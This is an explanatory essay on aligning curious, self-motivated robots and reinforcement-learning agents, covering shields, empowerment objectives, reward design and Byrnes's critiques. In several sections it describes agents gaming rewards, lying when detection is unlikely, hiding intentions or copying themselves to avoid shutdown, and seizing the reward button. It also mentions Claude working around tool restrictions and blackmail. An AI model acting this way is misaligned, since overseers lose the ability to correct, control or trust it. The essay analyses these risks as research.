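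The guarantee takes effect slowly when describing a situation requires many dimensions. With $n$ dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall after $T$ steps is proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. After a million steps, the bound falls to 3% of its starting value if $n$ is 1, but only to 53% if $n$ is 10. A robot with a camera would therefore need a far more compact description of its surroundings than the raw image. It would also need a good measure of similarity, because a loose shelf can look much like a firm one.

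### Restricting actions or changing goals

Some of these methods limit what the robot does, while others change what it is trying to achieve. One way to distinguish them is to consider how the robot would behave if engineers removed the safeguard after training.

| Method | What it changes | If engineers removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | The reward that shapes the policy | Careful habits would last until further training changed them |
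| Shield | The actions available | The robot could at once try what the shield had blocked |
| SOOPER | Mainly the actions, since the cautious policy can take over | The robot could follow its curiosity past the limit |
| Pessimism | How the agent judges uncertain results | The agent would go by averages and take more risks |
| Mentee | Who does the exploring | The agent would act on what it already believed |

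Only constrained optimisation makes harm count against the robot's reward. Even then, the robot may have learned just to avoid the harms its engineers measured, without any wider concern for people or property.

A shield that blocks a robot's unsafe actions may leave it curious about what those actions would reveal. This hardly matters for an arm that can't reach past its table, but it matters more for a capable agent that can look for ways around the shield. Claude did this with restrictions on its tools, although it was pursuing an assigned task. A restriction on actions has to cover every route the agent might find. An occasional gap would be less dangerous if the agent had no wish to do harm.

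### People's options as the goal

One proposal changes the goal by rewarding a robot for other people's empowerment instead of its own. The robot would try to give its owner as many options as possible, for example by clearing a hallway, without having to work out what the owner wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects anyone else present.

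Yang and colleagues used simulated grids of 5 by 5 cells containing a user, a bystander, walls and boxes. The assistant earned reward for the user's empowerment, measured over three steps. In a second version, it helped the user towards an inferred goal. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less control over what happened next than with an assistant that acted at random. The figures below come from 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each set of abilities.

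| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when it maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when it pursued the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no reason either to harm the bystander or to avoid harming them. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them didn't help the user.

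Being able to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and stopped them. The assistant that maximised empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them. A more capable assistant was therefore not always more harmful, and the choice of objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable.

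Yang and colleagues also tested a joint objective, which adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's. They used 110 other layouts with varied positions for the goals and the keys needed to reach them. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. That proportion is much higher than in the random layouts, so it is a poor guide to how often the problem would occur elsewhere. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Across all 106, the user earned significantly less reward under the joint objective.

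An assistant that maximizes the sum can still sacrifice one person's options for another's. If moving a box gives the user 0.5 bits, the assistant will move it when the bystander loses 0.4 bits but not when the bystander loses 0.6. Giving the bystander more weight could change that decision, but Yang and colleagues see no objective way to choose the weights. The assistant would also have to know what actions each bystander could take, so a household robot would need to know, for example, that a visiting toddler can't open doors yet.

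## Proposals to write the limits into the reward function

An assistant that serves its user's empowerment pursues an objective its designers chose in advance. Silver and Sutton would instead let the user keep correcting the objective, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, would make part of it permanent. Both plans use the reward to keep a self-motivated agent within limits, and Steven Byrnes has criticised both in detail.

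### Rewards that users can correct

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a neural network calculates the reward from things the agent can measure. If a user asks for help with fitness, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return their exam results. Users also report how satisfied they are, and the network changes how it combines the measurements. With a weighted sum, the simplest version, one optimisation runs inside another:

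$$\max_w F(\pi_w) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot x_t$$

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy $\pi_w$ that earns the most reward from the measurements $x_t$ under the weights $w$. At the upper level, a program adjusts the weights to increase the user's feedback $F$.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fitness assistant can encourage one of three habits:

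| Habit | Extra steps (thousands) | Extra sleep (hours) | Reward, equal weights | Reward, sleep weighted 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening walk | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Short walk and earlier bedtime | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Treadmill at midnight | 6 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

With equal weights, the assistant recommends the treadmill. When the exhausted user complains, the program raises the weight on sleep to 4, and the assistant recommends the earlier bedtime instead. So a few complaints can steer a lot of learning that nobody supervises.

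Silver and Sutton see this as a safety benefit. If an agent's paperclip factory began to worry people, the program could change the reward before the factory used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming the system, and they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### Fixed drives and guardrails

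LeCun set out his design in a 2022 position paper. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes its main passages on motivation. The agent uses a world model to predict where each plan would lead, then chooses the plan with the lowest total cost. The cost of a predicted state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

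The intrinsic costs, $\mathrm{IC}_i$, are hard-wired and could include pain (too much force on the robot's body), hunger (a low battery) and fear of fire. Others would fall when the robot enjoys human company, receives praise, sees people happy or meets a new situation. The trainable costs, $\mathrm{TC}_j$, come from a critic, a network that learns to predict later intrinsic costs. LeCun wants the intrinsic costs to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour.

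"Intrinsic" here means built in. Of these drives, only curiosity is intrinsic in the sense used so far.

LeCun restated the idea in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton had suggested giving AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*). LeCun called this a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he considers two guardrails imperative, submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife (The Decoder).

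LeCun expects such systems to be safe by construction, and compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low (Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*). He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which launched in January 2026 to build world models for uses such as factory robots, self-driving cars and surgical robots (Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes the planning half of the design, in which a person specifies a target state and the system works out which actions would lead there.

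A guardrail can be one more cost or a strict limit, and the choice can change what the robot does. Suppose the cup robot is carrying a knife past a child. Swinging its arm has a task cost of 2 and a predicted 1% chance of hitting the child. The guardrail multiplies that chance by 100, which adds 1 and brings the total cost to 3. Waiting for the child to move has a task cost of 6. If the robot adds up the costs, as in the 2022 paper, it swings its arm. If the guardrail rules out any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of contact, as LeCun's later wording suggests, the robot waits. But if its world model wrongly predicts a 0.05% chance, it swings its arm in both cases.

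In the 2022 paper's design, another module can also adjust the intrinsic costs for different situations. Making the drives immutable won't help much if that module can reduce a guardrail's cost term to zero.

### Earning the reward in unwanted ways

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience, but disagrees that their reward would control it. He starts with specification gaming, where an agent earns reward through behaviour its designers didn't want. The fitness assistant could tie the user's step tracker to a paint shaker or drug the user to increase their sleep. An agent given the Spanish goal and five years to reach it might steal money to pay for tutors or bribe the examiner.

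Adding two of these tricks to the earlier example shows why adjusting the weights may not help. Suppose the paint shaker adds 20,000 steps and the drug adds three hours of sleep. With weights $w_1$ on thousands of steps and $w_2$ on hours of sleep, the short walk and earlier bedtime earn $w_1 + 0.5w_2$. That beats the shaker only if $w_2$ is more than 38 times $w_1$, and beats the drug only if $w_1$ is more than 2.5 times $w_2$. These conditions can't both be true. The other two habits always lose to the shaker, so a trick is the best option under any positive weights. Byrnes calls the same problem with a hundred measurements a "100-dimensional snake pit".

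A designer could add heart rate to the measurements, which would expose the paint shaker trick. Byrnes expects the agent to find another, and he invites anyone to write down a reward function so that he can show how an agent would game it. This doesn't prove that every reward function fails, and he thinks a good one probably exists.

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answered that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change course, though he added that he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that if the reward counts signs of happiness, an agent could get more reward by forcing people to show those signs, or by altering people so that they do.

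How far an agent can go depends on its abilities. A fitness program on a phone can't pick up a paint shaker, but a household robot can. Designers could limit long schemes by rewarding only results within the next hour. Byrnes accepts that this might work, but it would prevent the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

### When the agent's values differ from its reward

Another objection applies even to a perfect reward function. The agent must choose a plan before it receives any reward, so it relies on its critic's estimate of the plan's value. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be highly rewarding, but their learned values count against it. Some people who are already addicted even take medicines that block the reward.

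For ordinary mistakes, experience corrects the critic. Suppose the cup robot's critic gives a value of 8 to washing cups in the fish tank, and the actual reward is −10. If the critic moves halfway towards the result, its estimate falls to

$$8 + 0.5 \times (-10 - 8) = -1$$

and the robot won't choose that plan again. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes says that this kind of error usually corrects itself in an agent that keeps learning. He names two exceptions. The agent may do something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function, or it may avoid the situations that would have corrected it. A commenter thought he still gave too little weight to the problem that Krakovna and Kramar studied, that many goals can fit the same training.

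LeCun's immutable costs don't solve this, because his critic still learns. LeCun also doesn't say how to program empathy, so Byrnes sketches one method. People would watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are happy and whether one is in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict the scores and then freeze it. This adds another problem, because the frozen network, like the critic, would have to judge situations unlike any in its training.

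Byrnes gives the example of a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin so that they praise it endlessly. Suppose the score is the sum of four good signs (contact with people, their joy, their company and their praise) minus their pain. This outcome gets 10 for each good sign and 0 for pain, or 40 in total. A pleasant family dinner might get $8 + 7 + 10 + 2 - 1 = 26$. The robot might not carry out the heroin plan, since the critic might rate it badly, but Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that.

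### Correcting an agent that plans ahead

Engineers routinely deal with such failures. They train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, and change the reward or the training environment. When an agent in a boat-racing game spins in circles to collect points, they can add waypoints along the course. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and thinks it will keep working for some time.

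He expects it to fail once an agent is good enough at planning. An agent that expects its programmers to stop it can prepare by hiding its intentions or copying itself to another computer, just as people who think the cafeteria may be closed bring a packed lunch. Silver and Sutton's upper level depends on the same loop, because users have to notice a problem before they can complain about it.

One commenter saw reason for optimism because, if reward hacking gets bad enough, AI systems will produce papers and programs that look good but don't work, and companies will have to solve the problem before they can build anything much more capable. Byrnes replied that people could wait before giving the reward. Someone who asks an AI to earn a billion dollars can check the bank account, allow time for unpleasant surprises, and then press a reward button. He thought this would produce useful, profitable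 agents without making them care about anyone, and that it would work until an agent could take control of the button.

The button works less well for safety research, because people may reward a convincing but wrong argument and never find out. The commenter was more hopeful, arguing that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. That is true of a formal proof but less clear for a claim about how an agent would behave if nobody could stop it.

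Current evidence fits the early part of Byrnes's story. Claude didn't hide the evidence in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents, so people can still find such faults, but nobody knows how long that will last.

### Cooperation without social drives

Byrnes's last objection is that an agent can understand people without caring about them. In his example, someone who sees a man queue for ice cream learns what the man wants and what queuing achieves, but has no reason to queue unless they want ice cream too. Most people also have an innate wish to fit in and be liked, so they are somewhat inclined to do as others do. An agent without such drives would treat norms as facts about how people behave. If following them was in its interest in 95% of situations, it would have no reason to follow them in the other 5%.

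Self-interest can still produce a lot of cooperation. Trade is usually more profitable than fighting because wars are expensive and skills are hard to steal. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a much more powerful agent might face neither obstacle.

The best counterexample is the language model, which often acts kindly although nobody programmed a drive for kindness. Byrnes accepts this, and explains that a model trained on text directly imitates what people write, so a friendly model is probably not hiding total indifference. He expects this protection to weaken as developers add more reinforcement learning. His objection therefore applies fully to a superlearner trained without human data, such as the one Ineffable Intelligence plans, and less to a robot that plans with a language model. Training on human text also teaches models bad behaviour, if Anthropic is right that Claude's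 blackmail came from stories about evil AI.

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents shared food only when a partner's hunger counted in their own reward, which supports the need for a social drive. But the program could read the partner's hunger as a number. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent reward term for a real person, and Byrnes says he doesn't know how the brain does it either.

### Objections that apply to curiosity

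Most of this would also apply to an agent with no curiosity. A robot rewarded only for clean cups could still find ways to raise the count without cleaning more cups, misjudge a new situation, hide from its programmers, or cooperate only while doing so increased its reward.

Byrnes worries that a curious agent built to LeCun's design may expect people to run out of interesting things for it to do, which would give it a reason to escape their control. Hunger and pain have similar effects, since an agent might prefer a charger that nobody can unplug. Leaving out all three drives wouldn't remove the incentive to seek control, because power is useful for ordinary goals too. Byrnes also thinks an agent may need curiosity.

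Curiosity also leads a robot into unfamiliar situations, where the frozen empathy network and the critic are least reliable. Byrnes considers penalising plans that are too unlike anything the agent has done before. He thinks the idea has some promise, but says the obvious versions would stop the agent from learning new things.

In the discussion of his essay, a commenter thought that LeCun's fixed costs would be calculated from the world model's internal description of a scene, not from raw images. Byrnes answered that the world model keeps learning, so the description would change while the costs stayed the same. If engineers had tied a guardrail to the 40th number in the description because it rose when a person was nearby, that number might track something else after a month of learning. Another commenter suggested changing the world model very slowly, perhaps over five years or more,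 so that people could keep up. That might suit a machine that does one job, but a robot built to explore would learn very little.

### Reward-function design as a field

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes argues that researchers have neglected the reward function, where these problems start. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. *Reward Function Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a book chapter on the history of the subject, also states that mainstream research has treated the reward as given.

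Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. A program can only penalise the lies it detects, so the penalty is really for getting caught. If a lie gains an agent 3 points of reward and the penalty is 10, lying raises its expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 30%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 3%, but an agent that is good enough at lying can stay below that too.

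Byrnes's companion piece, *Reward Function Design* (2025), collects the concepts he finds useful. The most important is the distinction between "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour or the state of the world, and rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity belongs to the second kind because the agent's own predictions determine the reward. Byrnes believes human sympathy does too. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so they can't escape the feeling by looking away.

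He suggests that the brain does this with a predictor that learns to recognise other people from faces, voices and touch. The predictor learns only while someone is present, but it still responds to thoughts about absent people. If it kept learning while they were absent, no face or voice would confirm its response, and the sympathy would fade. An engineer who copied this would need a way to read an artificial agent's thoughts and use them in its reward.

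The agent could learn to think in ways that a reader of its thoughts can't recognise. Byrnes takes this danger seriously and compares it to compassion fatigue, when people shut others out because feeling for them is too hard. In February 2026 he published what he called a "highly contingent" defence of training that uses such readings.

Byrnes also suggests that we stop adjusting an agent's desires before they fit the reward too closely. An agent that has learned to be helpful might then never learn that it could get more reward by threatening its user. But if the adjustment stops too soon, the agent is left with half-formed desires, and Byrnes thinks that simply stopping the adjustment at a set time would be too crude.

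Other people have added proposals in the comments. One recommends making agents averse to risk, so that they prefer a modest, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over. The suggested utility of wealth $w$ is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

which never exceeds 1, however much the agent gains. Suppose an agent starts with nothing, has a 90% chance of seizing unlimited wealth, and ends up with nothing if it fails. Rebellion is worth 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, a guaranteed payment of \$231 is worth slightly more, so the agent cooperates.

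This result is appealing, and it doesn't depend on what the agent would buy. But if the agent thinks there is only an 80% chance that people will pay, cooperation can never be worth more than 0.8 to it, whatever they offer. The proposal addresses this by giving the agent direct access to an automated account. The proposal also assumes that training produces an agent with this utility, and Byrnes's objection about learned values applies to that step too.

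The same commenter recommends work on goals that would let people shut down or monitor an agent without making it useless, but admits that the evidence comes mostly from toy models. Byrnes replies that describing a good motivation is different from designing a reward function, which has to be code that runs. A description can mention a human or an off switch in plain words, but for a reward function someone must work out which parts of a learned world model correspond to those words.

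Developers of language models already partly avoid this problem. A commenter on Byrnes's call for the field notes that a language model's reward can come from a second model that judges its behaviour against a written specification. The code then doesn't need its own definition of honesty, but the judge can still miss a well-hidden lie.

Someone else suggested using simulated societies of agents to search for good reward functions automatically. Byrnes thinks experiments will be needed to tune the strength of each drive, since people with extremely strong or weak drives tend to suffer for it. But the search needs a set of candidates that contains at least one good reward function, and he doesn't think anyone has found such a set. A simulation could also be misleading, because agents that learn compassion among other AIs might feel none for humans.

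## Giving human purposes to robots that set their own goals

Engineers who write a robot's reward function usually don't know which kitchen or shop the robot will work in. A group of European roboticists wants people to give robots general purposes, and the robots to work out what those purposes require in each place. Much of this work belongs to a project the EU funded from October 2022 to September 2026. ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots* says the project would demonstrate its robots in farming and food, educational entertainment, and industry and retail. CORDIS's *Purposeful Intrinsically motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots*, a report on the EU's research website, says the robots were supposed to set their own goals while meeting their users' needs.

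Those aims can conflict. A curious cup robot might search a visitor's handbag, drop glasses to find out how they break, or go into a bedroom its owner has put off limits. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes open-ended learning as probably the hardest case for alignment, because designers build these robots to explore without guidance.

### Learning everything or learning what matters

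Their starting point is a formula for what an open-ended learner should achieve:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau(g)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a \mid s, g, \theta)}\, R(g)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the robot's controller, and $g$ is a goal drawn from $\tau$, the distribution of all possible goals in that environment. The policy $\pi$ chooses an action $a$ in state $s$ to reach the goal, and $R(g)$ measures how well the robot does on $g$. The robot first explores with no task. People then give it tasks it didn't know about in advance, and the best controller has the highest average score.

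Suppose a robot has 400 hours to explore a kitchen where it could learn 200 tasks, ten of which involve cups. It can spend two hours on each task, or 40 hours on each of the ten cup tasks. The formula will probably favour the broad training, because 190 of the tasks don't involve cups, but an owner who only wants the cups washed would prefer the narrow training. Baldassarre and colleagues call this kind of learning "too open" because it doesn't account for what the user wants the robot for.

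### From a purpose to the fruit in the basket

In their framework, a human purpose is something that people want the robot to learn, do or avoid, wherever it is. The robot has its own internal versions of these purposes, which the paper also calls desires. Designers build in some desires, called needs, and the robot learns others, called missions, while it works. Keeping the battery charged is a need, and so is curiosity. Designers can narrow the robot's curiosity, for example by having it collect pictures of fruit to get better at recognising fruit.

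The paper's main example is a robot that sorts fruit:

1. A shopkeeper wants fruit sorted into different containers. This human purpose doesn't mention any particular fruit or container.
2. In this shop, it means bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate. In another shop, it might mean apples in a pot and pears on a plate. These are human goals.
3. The robot turns the request into a mission, also stated in general terms.
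4. It recognises the fruit and containers around it and forms a robot goal, which consists of the sensor readings it would get if the bananas were in the basket.
5. It learns movements that produce those readings.

The robot is aligned if its goal and the shopkeeper's goal correspond to the same physical state of the shop. Matching pictures wouldn't be enough, because if the robot holds a banana between its camera and the basket, the image might look right while the basket stays empty.

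In symbols, the purpose $P$ and the mission $M$ are sets of outcomes:

$$P = \{e : U(e) \neq 0\} \qquad M = \{m : f(m) \in P\}$$

The shopkeeper assigns each outcome $e$ a value $U(e)$, which is negative for anything the robot should avoid. The function $f$ translates an outcome $m$, as the robot represents it, into the shopkeeper's terms, so the robot values $m$ at $U(f(m))$. Suppose sorted fruit is worth 1 and crushed fruit −5. If $f$ translates "bananas squashed into the basket" as sorted fruit, the robot gives that outcome a value of 1 instead of −5.

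The framework therefore defines a correct mission only if we already have a correct translation $f$, which it doesn't supply. The definition is still useful because it separates a robot that misunderstood the shopkeeper from one that understood but misjudged the scene or couldn't grip a pineapple.

### Where the framework leaves work to do

Baldassarre and colleagues describe three ways to match a robot's desires to human purposes. Designers can build the purpose in, but they may describe it wrongly. Users can state it in words, but words are often ambiguous. Or the robot can infer it from examples that the user approves, but this takes the user's time and leaves several interpretations open. If the user approves of apples in a pot and pears on a plate, the robot might conclude that it should sort by kind, or that round things belong in pots.

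The robot also has to ground the purpose, which means finding the local goals that satisfy it. How many it should find depends on the user. Some users need only one good result. Others want the robot to be ready for any request of a certain type, so the paper proposes maximising its average competence across all the outcomes $G$ that fit the purpose:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \frac{\int_G R(o)\,do}{\int_G do}$$

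Suppose a robot can sort fruit in three ways, and succeeds at them 90%, 20% and 10% of the time. It scores 0.9, its best success rate, if the user needs only one way, and 0.4, the average, if the user wants all three. Scoring by the average encourages the robot to keep practising, but only at sorting fruit.

The robot must also choose between desires. In the paper's simplest scheme, each desire has a priority $\pi_i$ and a utility $U_i$, and the robot favours the situation with the highest total of $\pi_i U_i$. In a hypothetical scenario, a robot has a built-in need to recharge, with a priority of 2, and a mission to visit a person during the day, with a priority of 10. It keeps visiting and risks running out of power. At night the mission has no effect, but the robot disturbs a sleeping person it happens to pass on its way to the charger. The user lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives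 night visits a negative utility, after which the robot behaves well.

The priorities work only if the utilities are on a suitable scale. Suppose a visit has a utility of 1, and recharging has a priority of 2 and a utility of 4 times the fraction of the battery that is empty. If visits have a priority of 10, a visit is worth 10 and recharging is worth at most $2 \times 4 = 8$, so the robot never recharges by choice. If visits have a priority of 5, the robot recharges once the battery falls below 37.5%. But if recharging had a maximum utility of 2, it would never be worth more than 4, and the robot still wouldn't choose to recharge after the priority of visits was lowered to 5. A user who just wants company during the day is unlikely to know how the utilities are scaled or how this affects the priorities they should set.

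Baldassarre and colleagues also suggest that a robot could choose at random between incompatible desires, with higher-valued ones more likely:

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\beta \pi_i U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \pi_j U_j}}$$

This is risky for prohibitions. If staying out of the bedroom is worth 10, exploring it is worth 5 and $\beta$ is 1, the robot enters about seven times in a thousand decisions. They mention an alternative, a strict hierarchy in which the robot must satisfy safety purposes before any others. That seems better for the bedroom, but a robot that put avoiding breakages above everything else might never pick up a cup, because any cup could slip.

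### Steering curiosity towards useful things

Two experiments in 2025 tested whether a purpose can make exploration less wasteful. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, used a simulated arm on a table with three coloured cubes and two boxes. A user tells the robot, for example, to learn to manipulate blue objects. Then:

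1. One program turns the speech into text, and another identifies the objects on the table.
2. A language model chooses the objects that are relevant to the purpose.
3. The arm starts its practice near one of them.
4. The robot earns a reward with three equally weighted parts, for reaching situations where its world models disagree, for coming within 15 cm of a relevant object, and for lifting one at least 5 cm.

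The disagreement reward comes from LEXA, an earlier system that explores without a purpose. Cartoni and colleagues compared their robot with LEXA and with their own version of another system, ALAN, on 24 goals that involved posing the arm, reaching for cubes, pushing them, or putting them in boxes. Their robot did better with cubes of the chosen colour and learned to put them in boxes, which the other two hadn't begun to learn, but it lost some skill with the other cube.

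The lifting reward must have helped with the boxes, but it didn't depend on boxes or pushing, so the robot had learned more than the behaviour it was rewarded for. However, most conditions had only three training runs. The extra rewards also give the exploring policy an incentive to hold a blue cube in the air even after the world models agree about everything, because doing so still earns both bonuses.

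In *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning*, Morelli, Romero and colleagues (2025) had the robot learn its purpose from the user's rewards. They added a bias to H-GRAIL, the program that discovered its own goals at a table. The robot now favours goals that share features with situations the user has rewarded, including goals that haven't earned any reward yet. If the user rewards it for putting a mug in the dishwasher, it might try a bowl next.

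In a grid world and on a physical robot, the biased learner collected more rewards that mattered to the user than a learner with only intrinsic motivation. Its advantage was greatest when there were many distracting goals, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose five goals are useful and the bias makes each of them five times as likely to be chosen as any other goal. With ten goals in total, the share of practice spent on useful goals rises from 50% to 83%. With fifty, it rises from 10% to 36%, more than tripling.

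Both methods influence what the robot finds worth doing, but neither forbids anything. A robot with a strong interest in cups could still search a handbag for one.

### Turning requests into drives

The Spanish members of the group have also built a system that turns what a user says into numbers the robot can act on. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use three language-model stages:

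1. The first model rewrites the request as a clear description, asking questions until the user confirms that it has understood. It can also use a description of a picture showing the desired result.
2. The second model divides the description into missions and gives each one a weight.
3. The third model writes a drive for each mission, which is a formula that equals zero when the robot has fulfilled the mission and grows as the robot gets further from fulfilling it.

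The robot then explores and learns as before, but reducing these drives earns it rewards.

They tested the system on arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. For each task, they provided three pictures and wrote 15 vague requests of the kind a non-expert might make, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They scored each description by comparing it with an ideal one written by hand. A program converted both texts into lists of numbers and measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means that the two descriptions have the same meaning, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

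The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Without dialogue, pictures significantly improved the descriptions for two of the three tasks. Dialogue raised the scores to a consistently high level for every task, with or without pictures. Pictures mainly saved time, since users needed three rounds of questions on average with a picture and 4.5 without, sometimes as many as 11.

This score is a weak test of whether the robot has understood. A description that sent the red apple to the left and the green one to the right would share nearly all its words with the ideal description, so it would probably score well too. An expert's check of the missions and drives is better evidence. Dialogue made the missions much more likely to be valid, but the drives for stacking failed in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute these failures to ambiguity left over from the first stage.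 They noticed that a clear description produced essentially the same drives every time, while an unclear one often produced different drives. The robot could use this variation to decide when to ask another question.

Their apple example shows how hard it is to write a good drive even for a clear request. The robot should put the red apple on the right and the green one on the left. Two of the four drives are

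$$D_{\text{green in hand}} = |h - 1| + |x_r - x_g| + |y_r - y_g| \qquad D_{\text{green on left}} = \max(0,\ x_g - 0.5)$$

where $h$ is 1 when the gripper is holding something and 0 otherwise, $(x_r, y_r)$ is the position of the robot's hand and $(x_g, y_g)$ is the position of the green apple. The drive to get the apple to the left is 0.4 when the apple is at $x_g = 0.9$, and zero anywhere to the left of 0.5. It would also be zero if the apple had rolled off the left edge of the table, provided the sensors still reported its position.

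The missions can also work against each other. Holding the red apple has a weight of 0.2 and holding the green one a weight of 0.6. If the robot tried to minimise the weighted sum of its drives, the sum would be at least $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$ with both apples in place and an empty gripper. If the robot kept hold of the green apple above the left side of the table, 0.6 units from the red one, the sum would be $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, so it would do better never to put the apple down. The problem disappears if the program drops each mission once the robot has fulfilled it, so a user would need to know how the drives are combined as well as what they are.

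Finally, Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the whole system in simulation and on a physical robot. The user's purpose was for the robot to put a red cylinder in a box, and to press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, the robot consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum. They compared it with a robot guided only by novelty, which had nothing to steer it toward the box rather than anything else on the table.

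The system can evidently turn a clear request into behaviour that serves it. But none of the purposes tested was a prohibition. The tests also didn't put a mission in conflict with strong curiosity, for instance by placing an unfamiliar object where the robot would have to knock over the cylinder to examine it. This conflict matters most for robots with their own goals, and so far the framework handles it mainly through priorities that people have to choose. The language part should be easier to improve, because the first two stages used phi4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, and much stronger models are now available.

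### Accepting some misalignment

Duro, who helped devise the purpose framework, also co-wrote *Acceptable Misalignment* with van Lier and others, who assume that such methods will never work perfectly. They consider two ways to align a robot fully. One is to build a robot that makes its own moral choices. They doubt this is feasible, partly because it might require something like consciousness, and they note that an independent moral agent might not share our values anyway.

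The other approach is to give the robot a set of values. Someone has to choose them, and not everyone can take part. A short list leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain values that conflict. People's values also change, and engineers may be unable to encode all the exceptions. In CNRS News' *AI needs to align with human values*, another co-author, Raja Chatila, says of language models that "weak" alignment is possible but that an AI can't understand what human values really mean.

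Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible in theory as well as in practice. The argument is convincing if full alignment means satisfying everyone, since people want incompatible things. It is weaker for a single owner with a modest request, because a robot could do exactly what its owner wants with the cups even if philosophers never agree on a list of values. The argument also doesn't establish how large the remaining misalignment has to be.

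They argue more convincingly that a robot closer to full alignment isn't always more acceptable. Suppose one robot makes a single mistake in a thousand decisions, but it leaves the gas on and causes 10,000 units of harm. Another makes fifty mistakes in a thousand decisions, each of which breaks a cup and causes 5 units of harm. The second robot is misaligned fifty times as often but does only 250 units of harm.

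They therefore focus on residual risk, the risk that remains after people have taken precautions. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act uses the same idea. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall. The overall risk matters because small risks add up. But the Act doesn't fully explain how to decide what is acceptable, so van Lier and colleagues offer their three conditions as a way to decide.

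To show that a risk is limited, a developer would have to consider how likely the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. Sales alone don't justify the risk, because the people who bear it may be workers who had no say. The judgement must also stay open to revision because conditions change. One example is a playground that was safe until hotter summers made the equipment hot enough to burn children.

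### Four stages and an analogy with animals

People already live with autonomous creatures that don't share their values. A dog's owner can't predict everything it will do, but knows roughly what it is capable of from its body, its past behaviour and its surroundings. Van Lier and colleagues want robots to be unpredictable in the same predictable way, so that people can put up a fence or keep their distance. They propose introducing robots in four stages, as a social experiment that people can stop. For the cup robot, the stages might go like this:

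1. System alignment: engineers test the robot and make its appearance match its abilities. They might remove decorative eyes that can't see, because a parent could assume that the robot had noticed a child.
2. Context alignment: a group including kitchen workers, lawyers and ethicists lists what could go wrong in a canteen. It can approve the robot, reject it, send it back to the engineers or have the canteen adapted, for example by closing off an area for the robot.
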